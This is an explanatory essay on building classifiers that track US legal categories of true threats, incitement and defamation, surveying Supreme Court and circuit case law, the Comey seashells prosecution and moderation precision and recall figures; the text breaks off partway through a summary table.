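# Training classifiers to recognise true threats, incitement and defamation when courts dispute the boundaries

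## What does it mean for a classifier to track a legal category?

United States law protects most speech from punishment, including hateful and alarming speech, except for a few categories that courts define. A true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. Incitement is speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, though other countries define it more broadly. Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone that harms their reputation and is communicated to others with the required degree of fault. Lawyers call the conditions in each definition elements, and a message belongs to a category only if it meets all of that category's elements.

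Even lawyers confuse the categories. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi promised to go after "hate speech", for which the First Amendment has no exception. She then said she had meant "threats of violence that individuals incite against others". Calvert (2025) pointed out in *Online Hate Speech, Threats, and Incitement* that this phrase mixes up threats with incitement.

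A classifier is a program that sorts messages into classes. Platforms, schools, police forces and AI developers would have uses for one that sorts messages as a court would. A classifier tracks a legal category if its answers match the court's on hard messages as well as easy ones, and if its answers change when courts change the rule. Success on easy messages proves little, because checking for violent words would also sort many of them correctly.

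### One message, three questions

Suppose someone writes, "I'll shoot up the office tomorrow." Would a court call it a true threat? Does it break the platform's rules? Is the writer likely to attack? These are separate questions, and their answers often differ.

A court can find that a statement is a true threat even if nobody planned any violence. *Intent To Carry Out Threat*, an archived page of a U.S. Department of Justice manual, quotes a 1969 appeals court ruling on threats against the President. The ruling required only that the defendant made the statement intentionally, in circumstances where a reasonable person would foresee listeners taking it as a serious expression of an intention to do harm. The Supreme Court has since added a condition about the speaker's awareness, but it still doesn't require that he intend to carry out the threat. So an employee who owns no gun and wants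 only to frighten his manager may well make a true threat while posing little danger.

The reverse happens too, and it matters more for prevention. Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who actually attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Two-thirds of the attackers and near-attackers had, however, spoken or written in a way that suggested they were considering it, often to family or in a diary. A perfect detector of true threats, pointed at the targets' mail, would have missed every one of the 43. (The study could not count people whom a prompt response to a threat had stopped, as Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge.)

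Platform rules differ from both. A platform can forbid the office message outright, even as a joke, because it sets its own rules. Whether breaking a rule signals danger is a separate question, as a recent case shows. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the account through its efforts to detect "furtherance of violent activities". Reviewers also considered referring the account to the Canadian police. They decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A news report in the AI Incident Database lists eight dead and at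 least 25 injured.

One attack does not prove that the reviewers misjudged the evidence they had. But O'Leary added that the company had since loosened its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, means or timing, and that it would refer the same account today. The account's contents and the finding that it broke the rules were the same, and only the threshold for calling the police had changed. As O'Leary describes them, neither decision depended on whether the user had committed a crime.

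A classifier can therefore produce three different outputs:

- A **legal label** is a judgement that a message meets a named legal test, in a named jurisdiction, on a named date.
- A **policy label** is a judgement that a message breaks a platform's or developer's own rule.
- A **risk estimate** is an estimate of how likely the writer is to commit violence.

Different events would prove a legal label, a policy label and a risk estimate wrong. A court ruling can overturn a legal label, and the platform's own appeal process can overturn a policy label. A risk estimate has to be checked against what the writer does next, which is difficult because anyone who acts on the estimate may change the outcome.

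### How a classifier works

There are two main ways to build a classifier. The older is to collect messages that people have labelled and train a model to reproduce their labels. The newer is to give a large language model written instructions and ask it to apply them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written instructions with a method similar to the older one, in which the model sees past decisions in its prompt. They liken instructions to civil law, which works from codes, and examples to common law, which works from earlier rulings. The two methods performed equally well on random posts from the social network Bluesky, though using examples took about three times as much time and money with the strongest commercial models.

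Many classifiers score each message and flag those above a threshold that the operator picks. A false positive is a flagged message that does not belong to the category, and a false negative is a message that belongs but is not flagged. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Two figures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged messages that truly belong to the category, and recall is the share of messages in the category that the classifier flags. Majumdar and colleagues judged 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand to get a reference standard. Google's Gemini 3.5, with Bluesky's full policy in its instructions, reached a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55. It found two-thirds of the unsafe posts, and 45 of every 100 posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's deployed moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12,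 so it flagged nothing wrongly and missed about seven unsafe posts in eight. Which of the two is better depends on what a flag sets in motion. ("Unsafe" here takes in pornography and gore as well as threats, so these numbers do not measure skill at legal tests.)

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that belong to the category. Of the random posts, 2.7% were unsafe. The same model with the same instructions had a precision of 0.88 on a second set of posts, which Bluesky had already labelled and of which 84% were unsafe. The two sets also contained different kinds of posts, but the difference in base rate alone accounts for much of a gap like that. True threats are probably far rarer than unsafe posts in general.

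Whichever approach the builders choose, they need a specification, which is a set of written rules for what annotators or a model should count as a case of the category. Platform specifications are long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words for Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta. The American test for incitement fits in a sentence, but the rest of the specification is spread across decades of rulings.

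Specifications for legal categories vary in how much they spell out. At GermEval 2026, a competition in German-language text processing, one team trained a model to find insults and defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. The instruction, printed in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), excludes factual criticism, general negative opinions and rudeness aimed at nobody in particular, but for what counts it only refers to the statute. The model has to infer the elements of each offence from its labelled examples and whatever German law it learned in earlier training. The dataset in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) comes with rules for specific hard cases. A death threat counts even if the writer could hardly carry it out. An ordinary user's post about military force does not count, but the same post from the President might, so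 annotators have to know who wrote it.

The wording of a model's instructions can also partly substitute for a threshold. The Nuremberg model outputs only a label, so there is no score to adjust. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding Bluesky's detailed rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

### Why people disagree about a label

Two annotators who label the office message differently may not be having the same disagreement.

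Annotators who disagree about whether a message is a true threat may be following different courts. Colorado convicted Billy Counterman of stalking a musician through online messages, under an objective test based on how a reasonable person would view the words. In 2023 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction and required at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The Free Speech Center's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)* records that Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and would have let the objective test stand. An annotator using Colorado's old test and one using the new test can label the same message differently and both be correct, so a legal label needs a jurisdiction and a date.

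Courts may also share a rule and apply it differently. A June 2026 case before Randolph Moss, a federal judge in Washington, was much more about what a protest flag reading "8647" meant than about what a true threat is. To "86" something is slang for getting rid of it and, less often, for killing; Donald Trump is the 47th president. The government argued that after recent assassination attempts the flag was a true threat. *Numbers, Seashells, and Social Media* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that Moss considered the dictionary, the absence of any violent symbol and the demonstration for impeachment around the flag, and found on the record before him that the flag was not a true threat.

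Annotators and models also disagree about how to apply categories, though on a smaller scale. Two of Majumdar's colleagues labelled every post independently and reached a kappa of 0.813, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but a third person still had to settle the remaining disagreements. When two of the models the team tested split over whether a post was "rude" or safe, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it.

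The remaining possibility is that the annotators lack a fact. Federal prosecutors in North Carolina have charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over the same numbers. Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, relates that in May 2025 Comey posted a photograph of seashells that spelled out "86 47", with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk", and that a grand jury later indicted him on two felony charges. Moss's ruling does not bind the court there. Comey's lawyers call the post protected political speech, according to PBS NewsHour's *Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat* (2026), and Comey maintains that he did not realise some people associate the numbers with violence. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) answered that a jury must decide after hearing evidence of the context. In late September the judge moved the trial into 2027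 without deciding the motions to dismiss, Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026) reports. Annotators cannot learn from the photograph what Comey knew. Defamation presents the same difficulty, because they cannot tell from the sentence "The mayor took a bribe" whether the mayor took one.

It helps to distinguish disagreement between courts, uneven application and missing facts, because each needs a different remedy. If courts disagree, someone has to choose which court to follow. Clearer instructions and more annotators will reduce uneven application. Neither helps when a fact is missing, because ten annotators can agree about a stranger's intentions and still be guessing. In such cases the specification needs a default. Another GermEval team notes in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) that undecided steps could be treated as "punishable",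 and calls this defensible if the aim is to select posts for human review.

Clearer instructions cannot settle every case, because legal rules have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called open texture, a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. Legal rules use general words, which have plain cases and doubtful ones that no drafter can foresee in full. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but its wording leaves open whether it covers roller skates, so a court that faces the question has to make a choice. "Serious expression of intent" also has doubtful cases, and seashells may well be one of them.

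When a message is borderline, there is no settled answer for a classifier to learn, so it can at most predict what a court would choose. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that law in general is nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do. That description fits a classifier's legal labels rather well, but Hart rejected it as an account of law because officials and law-abiding citizens treat rules as standards they ought to follow and do not merely predict what courts will do.

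### Who acts on a flag

Platforms use flags to label, hide or remove posts. Bluesky mainly applies nine labels. Majumdar and colleagues report that software assigns the six that cover sexual content, graphic media and self-harm. Human moderators assign the other three: "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

AI developers monitor conversations with their own models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained reviewers who can then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. The company says it contacts the police when the risk to others looks imminent and credible. It says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may miss intent or nuance.

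Schools care more about whether a student poses a threat than whether he made one. Education Week (2019) illustrates this with two versions of one incident. In the first, the student apologises and administrators check on his progress over the following month. In the second, he is evasive and has a record of aggression, so the team warns the other student's family and starts planning a suspension. The National Threat Assessment Center's *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (2018), a US Secret Service guide, recommends setting a low threshold for offering a student help and immediately notifying local police of any report that involves weapons or threats of violence.

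According to Police1's *How the Secret Service investigates threats before they become attacks*, the Secret Service responds to a reported threat by investigating whether the person has the intent and the capability to carry out violence. Police who deal with online insult and defamation want something closer to a tool for sorting posts. The MUCnoHARM team designed its classifier to help them and content moderators flag posts of possible "criminal relevance", and left human experts to decide whether anyone should be punished.

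## What do courts still dispute about true threats?

Anyone reviewing a flagged message has to know which legal test to apply. In the United States, the test for true threats comes mainly from four Supreme Court decisions spread over 54 years, each of which answered a narrow question. Lower courts have had to decide the remaining questions, often differently, so anyone who writes a specification has to choose among their answers.

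### From Watts to Counterman

Robert Watts, who had just been drafted for the Vietnam War, told a small group at a protest that if anyone ever forced a rifle on him, the first person he wanted in his sights was "L.B.J." A jury convicted him of threatening President Lyndon Johnson, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Watts v. United States* (1969) because it considered the remark political hyperbole and not a true threat. Its brief explanation cited the political setting, the condition attached to the remark and the listeners' laughter, and lower courts have weighed those factors ever since. *Searching for Truth in the First Amendment's True Threat Doctrine*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the Court hardly explained why those facts made the remark hyperbole, which makes the ruling hard to apply to other speakers.

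*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned a state law that banned burning a cross to intimidate and let jurors infer that intent from the burning alone. The Court rejected the provision on inferring intent because a burning cross can also be political expression, and only the facts of a case can show which it is. The decision contains the Court's first definition of a true threat, a statement by which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent to commit" unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker doesn't have to plan to carry out the threat, because the Court treated the fear it causes as a harm in itself.

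But "means to communicate" is ambiguous. It could require that the speaker wants to frighten someone, or only that he means to say words a reasonable person would find threatening. The federal appeals courts, each of which sets precedent for a region called a circuit, disagreed about which reading was correct.

*Elonis v. United States* (2015) left the split unresolved. Anthony Elonis had posted rap lyrics on Facebook with apparent threats against his ex-wife. The federal threats statute does not mention intent, but the Court held that prosecutors had to prove more than that a reasonable reader would see a threat. Proof that Elonis meant to threaten, or knew that readers would see a threat, would be enough. The Court relied on general principles of criminal law and did not decide what the First Amendment requires, or whether recklessness would satisfy the statute. Justice Samuel Alito would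 have held that recklessness was enough under both. He also refused to exempt song lyrics, because a clever person could then disguise a real threat as rap. He concluded that Elonis was not just making art because Elonis had a history of abusing his wife and had apparently tried to make sure she saw the posts.

The constitutional question returned in the case of Billy Counterman, a Colorado man convicted of stalking a musician. Between 2014 and 2016 he sent her hundreds of Facebook messages, opening a new account each time she blocked him. FindLaw's text of the opinions quotes some that were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"), some that suggested he was watching her, and a few that envisaged harm ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you" and "Die."). She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The messages were the only evidence the state planned to present at trial.

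Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, set the standard at recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see a threat. She reasoned that some proof of awareness is necessary because a purely objective test would deter people from lawful speech, and the Court already demands such proof for defamation, obscenity and incitement. She considered recklessness enough because it has worked in defamation law for more than half a century without much pressure to raise the standard. In her view, incitement needs a stricter standard only because it is so close to ordinary political advocacy.

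Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in most of her opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed that Counterman's conviction could not stand and that the state must prove some mental state. She accepted recklessness as enough in a stalking case but would not have decided whether it is enough in other cases, partly because neither side had argued for recklessness. For a single utterance, she thought history and precedent support requiring intent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas joined, defended the objective test. She argued that the Constitution does not protect true threats and that a state can punish some other kinds of unprotected speech without proving what the speaker realised. She warned that a deluded speaker, or one who leaves no evidence of his thinking, may now escape liability. Thomas also dissented separately, criticising the defamation precedent the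 majority had relied on.

Kagan and Sotomayor also disagreed about whether the speaker's mental state is part of what makes a statement a true threat, which affects how annotators can label messages. In Kagan's view, a statement can be a true threat "based solely on its objective content", and the mental state is a further condition for punishing the speaker. Sotomayor would include intention in the definition. Kagan's view is the law, so annotators can sensibly label a message as objectively threatening while leaving the speaker's mental state blank, although that label doesn't establish whether he committed a crime. Under Sotomayor's definition, they could not call the message a true threat until they knew what he intended.

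Recklessness is also only the constitutional minimum, and a statute can require more. In the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina and several nearby states, convicting someone of threatening the President requires a true threat made "knowingly and willfully", according to The Popehat Report, a legal newsletter. A legal label must therefore specify the statute as well as the court and the date.

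### What lower courts still have to settle

Counterman was convicted of stalking, and it is unclear how far his case governs repeated contact in general. Colorado's statute punishes repeated communication that causes serious emotional distress. Sotomayor argued that a state which punishes someone for forcing contact on another person is not simply punishing the content of his words, so the true-threats doctrine need not apply. The majority applied it anyway. A court that follows her reasoning could uphold a conviction for sending a hundred friendly messages to someone who had blocked the sender, without asking whether he realised that they might sound violent. A classifier that assesses one message at a time would flag none of them.

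Civil protection orders raise a similar problem. Kagan wrote about prosecutions, but Barrett warned that the new rule would also hamper restraining orders. A judge who orders someone to stay away and stop writing does not convict him, which is a reason to require less proof of his state of mind, but the order does restrict what he may say in future.

The emotional distress in Colorado's statute is different from the harm that the speaker threatens, which must be unlawful violence to meet the Court's definition. A threat to get someone fired or to publish her photographs may well cause distress and may break other laws, but it does not fit that definition. Whether the threatened act is unlawful can also matter. In *United States v. Landham* (2001), the Sixth Circuit held that the trial court should have dismissed an indictment for threatening a kidnapping, in part because the law did not allow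 a kidnapping charge against a parent who took his own child.

Courts agree that they should ask how a reasonable person would understand the words, but they describe that person differently. In the 1969 appeals ruling in the Justice Department's manual, the court asked what a reasonable speaker would foresee, while the Fourth Circuit asks how an ordinary recipient familiar with the context would understand the words. It is unclear how much of the context that recipient should know. Sotomayor pointed out that the norms of angry talk vary between communities and that outsiders more easily misread religious and cultural minorities. She cited research on how people perceive rap lyrics as threatening, and imagined a teenager going to prison for sending violent lyrics to another student.

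Jamal Knox, a teenager, recorded a rap song with violent lyrics about the police and about two Pittsburgh officers in particular, and was sentenced to multiple years in prison. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2018, relying on the lyrics and four contextual factors. *Searching for Truth in the First Amendment's True Threat Doctrine* calls the court's treatment of context "surface level at best".

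In *United States v. Hunt* (2023), the Second Circuit favored leaving the matter to jurors. It wrote that the test relies on "the sensibilities of ordinary people" and that judges are no better equipped to apply it, and perhaps less so. Sotomayor worried about those sensibilities because jurors bring their own background knowledge and media habits to the question. If she is right, two honest juries can give the same message different labels.

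In 2026 the Fifth Circuit also favoured leaving the question to juries, in a case about how the setting affects a message's meaning. Prosecutors had charged James Burger over a message that he allegedly wrote in a chatroom in January 2025. The writer predicted an event at a music festival that would attract Christians, gave a date in the Islamic calendar, and hoped that "we will attain martyrdom". In the United States' *Government's Post-Hearing Supplement in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, prosecutors called this a true threat on its face. The trial judge dismissed the charge before trial after concluding that the message was part of role-play in an online game. The Fifth Circuit reversed because the meaning of the role-play was a disputed question of fact, and the judge had decided it without the evidence that a trial would have produced.

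Other courts have been more willing to end a case early. *James B. Comey Jr.'s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (Comey, 2026) collects decisions in which judges dismissed threat charges because no reasonable person could have seen a true threat. In one, a Missouri appeals court found that the defendant had been engaging in sports-rivalry hyperbole. These rulings conflict with *Burger* less than they seem to. The Fifth Circuit said that in one of its own earlier dismissals, the parties had apparently agreed on the context. A trial is much more likely when the parties disagree about context.

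Burger's message also left the target vague. The definition in *Black* refers to "a particular individual or group", and it isn't clear that Christians at an unnamed festival are particular enough. The Fifth Circuit revived the charge because of the dispute over role-play, so its decision is weak evidence on whether such a target is particular enough.

A conditional statement can still be a true threat. Drawing on *Watts*, the Fourth Circuit considers whether the speaker was joking, addressing the public or expressing political opposition, and whether the statement was conditional. Watts's statement depended on his being inducted into the army, which he had said he would never allow. But in *United States v. Lockhart* (2004), the court found a true threat in a statement that if George Bush refused to "see the truth", "I will personally put a bullet in his head". A specification would misclassify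 Lockhart's statement if it excluded every sentence containing "if", and Watts's if it ignored conditions.

Veiled threats can also be true threats. In *United States v. Bly* (2007), the defendant mailed firearms practice targets with bullet holes near the centre, along with a warning of "tragic consequences" if "class warfare" continued. The Fourth Circuit readily read the targets and the warning together as a true threat.

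Harder cases arise when the speaker wants somebody else to commit the violence. In *United States v. White* (2012), the defendant wrote on a website that an activist "must be killed". The Fourth Circuit accepted that he was calling for someone to kill the man but found no true threat, because he had not said he would do it himself. The Tenth Circuit qualified this in *United States v. Wheeler* (2015). Wheeler had called on his "religious followers" to take violent action, and the court reasoned that such an appeal can be a threat if a reasonable person might believe the followers are subject to the speaker's will. That reasoning could cover an order to a gang but probably not a post addressed to everybody on the internet.

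If an appeal to the public is not a threat, the government can still try to prove incitement, though that is harder. Counterman's "Die." is hard to classify as a threat or an appeal because it does not express an intention to act. The Colorado courts found that his messages as a whole amounted to a true threat. The Supreme Court vacated the conviction over his mental state without ruling on whether his words were a true threat.

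Courts also differ over how much weight to give events after a message is sent. Many treat the reactions of recipients and police as evidence that the message was threatening. In a 1990 Fourth Circuit case, the FBI and the Supreme Court's police had taken seriously a letter that told a justice she was "to die". Retractions generally count for less, and the Eighth Circuit held in 2022 that retracting a threat does not undo it. But in his ruling on the "8647" protest flag, Judge Moss considered a group member's later statement to officers that he or she wanted Trump to live forever, while rotting in jail.

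### The seashells prosecution

The case against James Comey raises several of these disputes. On 28 April 2026 a grand jury charged him with threatening the President's life and with sending a threat across state lines. Both counts rest on the photograph of the shells that he posted on Instagram on 15 May 2025. In July his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the indictment because the post was not a true threat. They deny that he meant any harm, but they chose to argue in the motion only about the post's objective meaning, not his mental state.

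The United States (2026) answered in August that an objective viewer could read the post as "Kill President Trump". Its main authority is *Cassell's Dictionary of Slang*, which gives "to get rid of" as the older sense of "86" and adds "to kill, to murder" from the 1970s. A Wikipedia entry that was online on the day of the post repeated the second sense. A 1991 newspaper report from the Gulf War used "eighty-sixed" for soldiers killed in action, and a former mob boss told the FBI that everyone in his world knew that 86 meant "kill". Both sides cite the same Merriam-Webster article, which mentions the meaning "to kill" and explains that the dictionary omits it because it is recent and rare.

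Prosecutors may also have asked a chatbot. Cushing and Masnick write in *james comey*, a page of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that the government relied partly on "AI prompts" to argue for a violent meaning. The blog is openly hostile to the prosecution and doesn't give the prompts or the answers. The August brief cites only the human sources above for the meaning of "86". A chatbot's answer would add little to those sources. It could confirm that the violent sense exists, which nobody denies, but the legal question is how a reasonable viewer would have understood this particular post.

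The defence has a good deal of evidence on that question. A former Republican official named a political action committee "Eighty-Six Trump" in 2019. Matt Gaetz, then a Republican congressman, boasted in 2024 that "we've now 86'd" three party leaders, who were all still alive. A conservative commentator posted "86 46" while Joe Biden was the 46th president, and demonstrators carried "86 47" signs and flags in the months before Comey's walk on the beach. Even the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said that the phrase "is used constantly".

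Reason reports that before Comey's post, Amazon sellers had offered more than 200,000 products with "86 47" or a variant for an earlier president, and that these products had prompted no federal inquiries. Comey's lawyers submitted the figure with a separate motion accusing the government of singling him out. The figure combines several presidents and counts products offered, not sold; the July memorandum puts purchases of such merchandise only in the thousands. Still, it is strong evidence of how people ordinarily use the phrase. If almost everyone who displays it is expressing political opposition, a reasonable viewer would assume that meaning unless given a reason not to.

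The government relies on context, and some of its evidence is weaker than the rest. It lists assassination attempts and plots against Trump, but four of them took place in 2026, long after anyone first saw the shells. The earlier ones are more relevant because a viewer in May 2025 would have remembered the shooting at Butler, Pennsylvania. The government does not allege that any of the incidents involved the phrase "86 47". Moss had already heard a similar argument in the flag case, and Calvert notes in an essay for AEI that the hostile political climate did not sway him.

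Prosecutors also quote at length from *FDR Drive*, a thriller by Comey about a media personality who names his enemies and leaves his fans to attack them. The novel came out five days after the post, and Comey (2026) objects in *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* that readers could not have used an unpublished book to interpret the photograph. At most, the novel might show what Comey knew about indirect calls to violence.

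The same goes for several other exhibits. Comey took the photograph at 1:56 p.m. At 3:12 his wife sent him a definition of "86" as "to get rid of or refuse service", and he posted the picture two minutes later. That suggests he had thought about what the numbers meant, though the definition she sent was not violent. When his publishing agent told him the next day that he had gone viral, he replied, "Not my intention, but I'll be OK if it sells books." A jury could find that reply relevant to recklessness, but it has no bearing on how a stranger scrolling through Instagram would have understood the shells.

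Reactions to the post are better evidence, since they at least come from people who saw it or heard about it. Two residents of the beach town alerted the local police chief, and a relative texted Comey's wife that the phrase was "a call for violence no matter how you spin it". The defence answers that the FBI's and the Secret Service's interest proves nothing, because otherwise the government could turn any speech into a threat by investigating it. That is a fair point about the agencies, but it doesn't apply to the text from the relative, who had no reason to help prosecutors.

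But the relative's text also supports the strongest argument for the defence. The relative described the post as a call for violence, and Trump accused Comey of "calling for assassination". Neither claimed that Comey was announcing an attack of his own. Under *White*, which binds the trial court, a call for others to kill someone is not a true threat, so Comey can win even if the court rejects his whole argument about slang. The government replies that *White* did not concern words that could mean "kill", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the defendant in that case wrote that a man "must be killed". The government also relies on *Wheeler*, but that decision comes from another circuit and depends on the defendant having followers who might obey. The August brief calls Comey "a charismatic leader" who sent "a coded message to his followers", but that sounds more like incitement,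 which the indictment does not charge.

The government's argument about timing is stronger. The Fourth Circuit has said that juries should generally decide whether something is a true threat, and a judge considering a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the indictment, which in this case contains very little detail. Prosecutors cite *Burger* and point out that Comey's own lawyers rely on merchandise, protest signs and earlier Instagram posts that the grand jury never mentioned. They distinguish Moss's ruling on the grounds that he had evidence before him and that the flag flew at a demonstration for impeachment. Comey's lawyers respond that *Burger* involved the customs of a particular online game, whereas anybody can use dictionaries and public records to look up the ordinary meaning of "86 47". They compare the task to interpreting a statute, which judges do without a jury.

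In late October, with the trial postponed and the motion undecided, Roberts and two colleagues at the legal publication Lawfare still thought the case "may well go to trial". Roberts also described two other pending motions that could expose the government's investigation to scrutiny before any trial.

How the case can be used as a labelled example will depend on how the judge rules. If the judge dismisses it because reasonable people read "86 47" as politics, the ruling would be a precedent about the phrase. If the judge instead relies on *White*, the ruling would cover open calls for murder addressed to the public and leave the meaning of the numbers undecided. If the motion fails because a jury should hear the evidence, the post would have no legal label until the trial.

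## How much of a legal test can be read from the words alone?

Most of the argument in the Comey case concerns facts outside the photograph, and incitement and defamation cases are similar. The message provides little evidence on some elements of those tests.

### Incitement

Calvert explains that incitement, unlike a threat, urges other people to act. The American test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm, where a cameraman filmed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. The leader said in a speech that if the government went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court reversed the conviction, holding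 that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the prosecution has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. The Court did not apply those elements to the defendant's speech. It struck down the Ohio statute because the law covered mere advocacy, so the opinion gives annotators the rule but no example of how to apply it.

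Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a single sentence in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Antiwar demonstrators at Indiana University had blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies had walked them back to the kerb. Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, then said either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again". The parties never established which. The sheriff immediately arrested him. Two witnesses testified that Hess was facing the crowd but did not seem to be urging it back into the street or addressing anyone in particular, and that he was no louder than the people around him. The Court concluded that at best he was counselling moderation for the moment, and at worst advocating lawbreaking at some indefinite future time.

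Justice William Rehnquist dissented, with two colleagues. He thought that a man who says such a sentence loudly while facing a crowd may well be exhorting it, and that the trial court had been free to disbelieve two defence witnesses. The words fit his reading about as well as the majority's. The majority relied on testimony about whom Hess was addressing and how he sounded, which would not appear in a transcript. A transcript also could not reliably show whether his last word was "later" or "again", and "later" helps Hess much more.

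The U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) is an even harder case. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966. In April 1969, three days after a young Black man was shot dead during an encounter with police, Charles Evers, a local leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, spoke to several hundred people. He told them that if "we catch any of you" in the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued for their lost business. The Court admitted that listeners might have taken Evers to be inviting violence, or at least trying to frighten them, but held that the First Amendment protected his speeches.

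The Court relied partly on what happened after Evers spoke. The trial judge had found no violence after the 1969 speech, and the violence of 1966 had come weeks or months after a speech Evers gave that April, with one possible exception. The Court wrote that if violence had followed his strong language, his liability would have been "a substantial question". This was a suit for damages, so it mattered whether there were any unlawful acts for which Evers could be liable. Even so, anyone labelling the 1969 speech on the evening he gave it could not have known whether violence would follow, which the Court took into account.

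### Defamation

Defamation has more elements, and the one that seems easiest to judge from the words alone is whether the writer states a fact or an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newspaper column about a brawl at a high school wrestling match. The state athletic association had suspended the team after a hearing, and a court had overturned the suspension. The columnist wrote that anyone at the match "knows in his heart that Milkovich and Scott lied at the hearing" after swearing to tell the truth. Milkovich was the wrestling coach and Scott the school superintendent.

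The Court refused the newspaper's request for a separate constitutional protection for opinion. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts about Jones, and it can hurt him as much as "John Jones is a liar". But nobody could prove false a speaker's opinion that Mayor Jones "shows his abysmal ignorance" by accepting Marx and Lenin. The Constitution also protects exaggeration that nobody would take literally. In an earlier case, a newspaper reported that people called a property developer's negotiating position "blackmail", and the Court held that even a careless reader would have understood the word as an insult to his tactics.

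These rules are fairly clear, but judges who applied them to the wrestling column reached opposite results. The Ohio Supreme Court, in a suit that Scott had brought, held that the column was opinion, partly because it appeared on the sports page, where readers expect invective. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a reasonable factfinder could take it as an accusation of perjury. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with almost all of the majority's law but dissented. He pointed out that the columnist had not attended the court proceeding and wrote "apparently" and "probably" where he lacked direct knowledge. All of these judges had the full text and still disagreed, so some of the difficulty in labelling will remain however much evidence a platform collects.

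Falsity is different because a reader cannot establish it from the words alone. The Court said one could test the perjury accusation by comparing what Milkovich told the athletic association with what he later told the trial court. A claimant who sues a news organisation over speech on a matter of public concern has to prove that the speech is false. The Court has accepted that this rule protects some false statements that nobody can prove false.

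The statement must also be about the claimant. L. B. Sullivan, an elected official in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a newspaper advertisement that criticised police action against civil rights demonstrators. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) records his argument that the criticism referred to him because he supervised the police. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *The New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Court rejected the jury's finding in his favour on this point because the statements referred to the Montgomery police and not to him. A program that extracts names from text would have reached the right answer here, but it would fail on a post that names nobody when every reader in a small town knows whom the writer means.

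Under the fault rule in *Sullivan*, a public official has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), it let the states choose a standard for private claimants, as long as they require some fault. A careless but honest mistake about a shopkeeper may therefore be defamation when the same mistake about a senator is not. According to a footnote in *Milkovich*, the sentence "I think Jones lied" can be false either because Jones did not lie or because the speaker does not really think he did. The speaker's insincerity can help prove fault, but it cannot be read from the sentence alone.

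The remaining elements are publication and harm. Publication means only that someone other than the subject received the statement, so an accusation sent only to the person accused doesn't count. Harm means damage to the person's standing in a community, and communities differ about what is shameful.

### Where the evidence lies

The table sets out the three tests by element. Where it lists more than one place for an element, the first is usually the more important. Where it lists "speaker's mind", a court has to infer the answer from the other places, because nobody can observe what a speaker is thinking.

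| Test | Element | Where the evidence lies | What a reviewer would look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| True threat | Reasonable people would see a serious expression of intent to commit violence | Message, conversation | Wording, forum, earlier exchanges |
| True threat | The threatened act is unlawful violence | Message, outside world | The act described, the law on that act |
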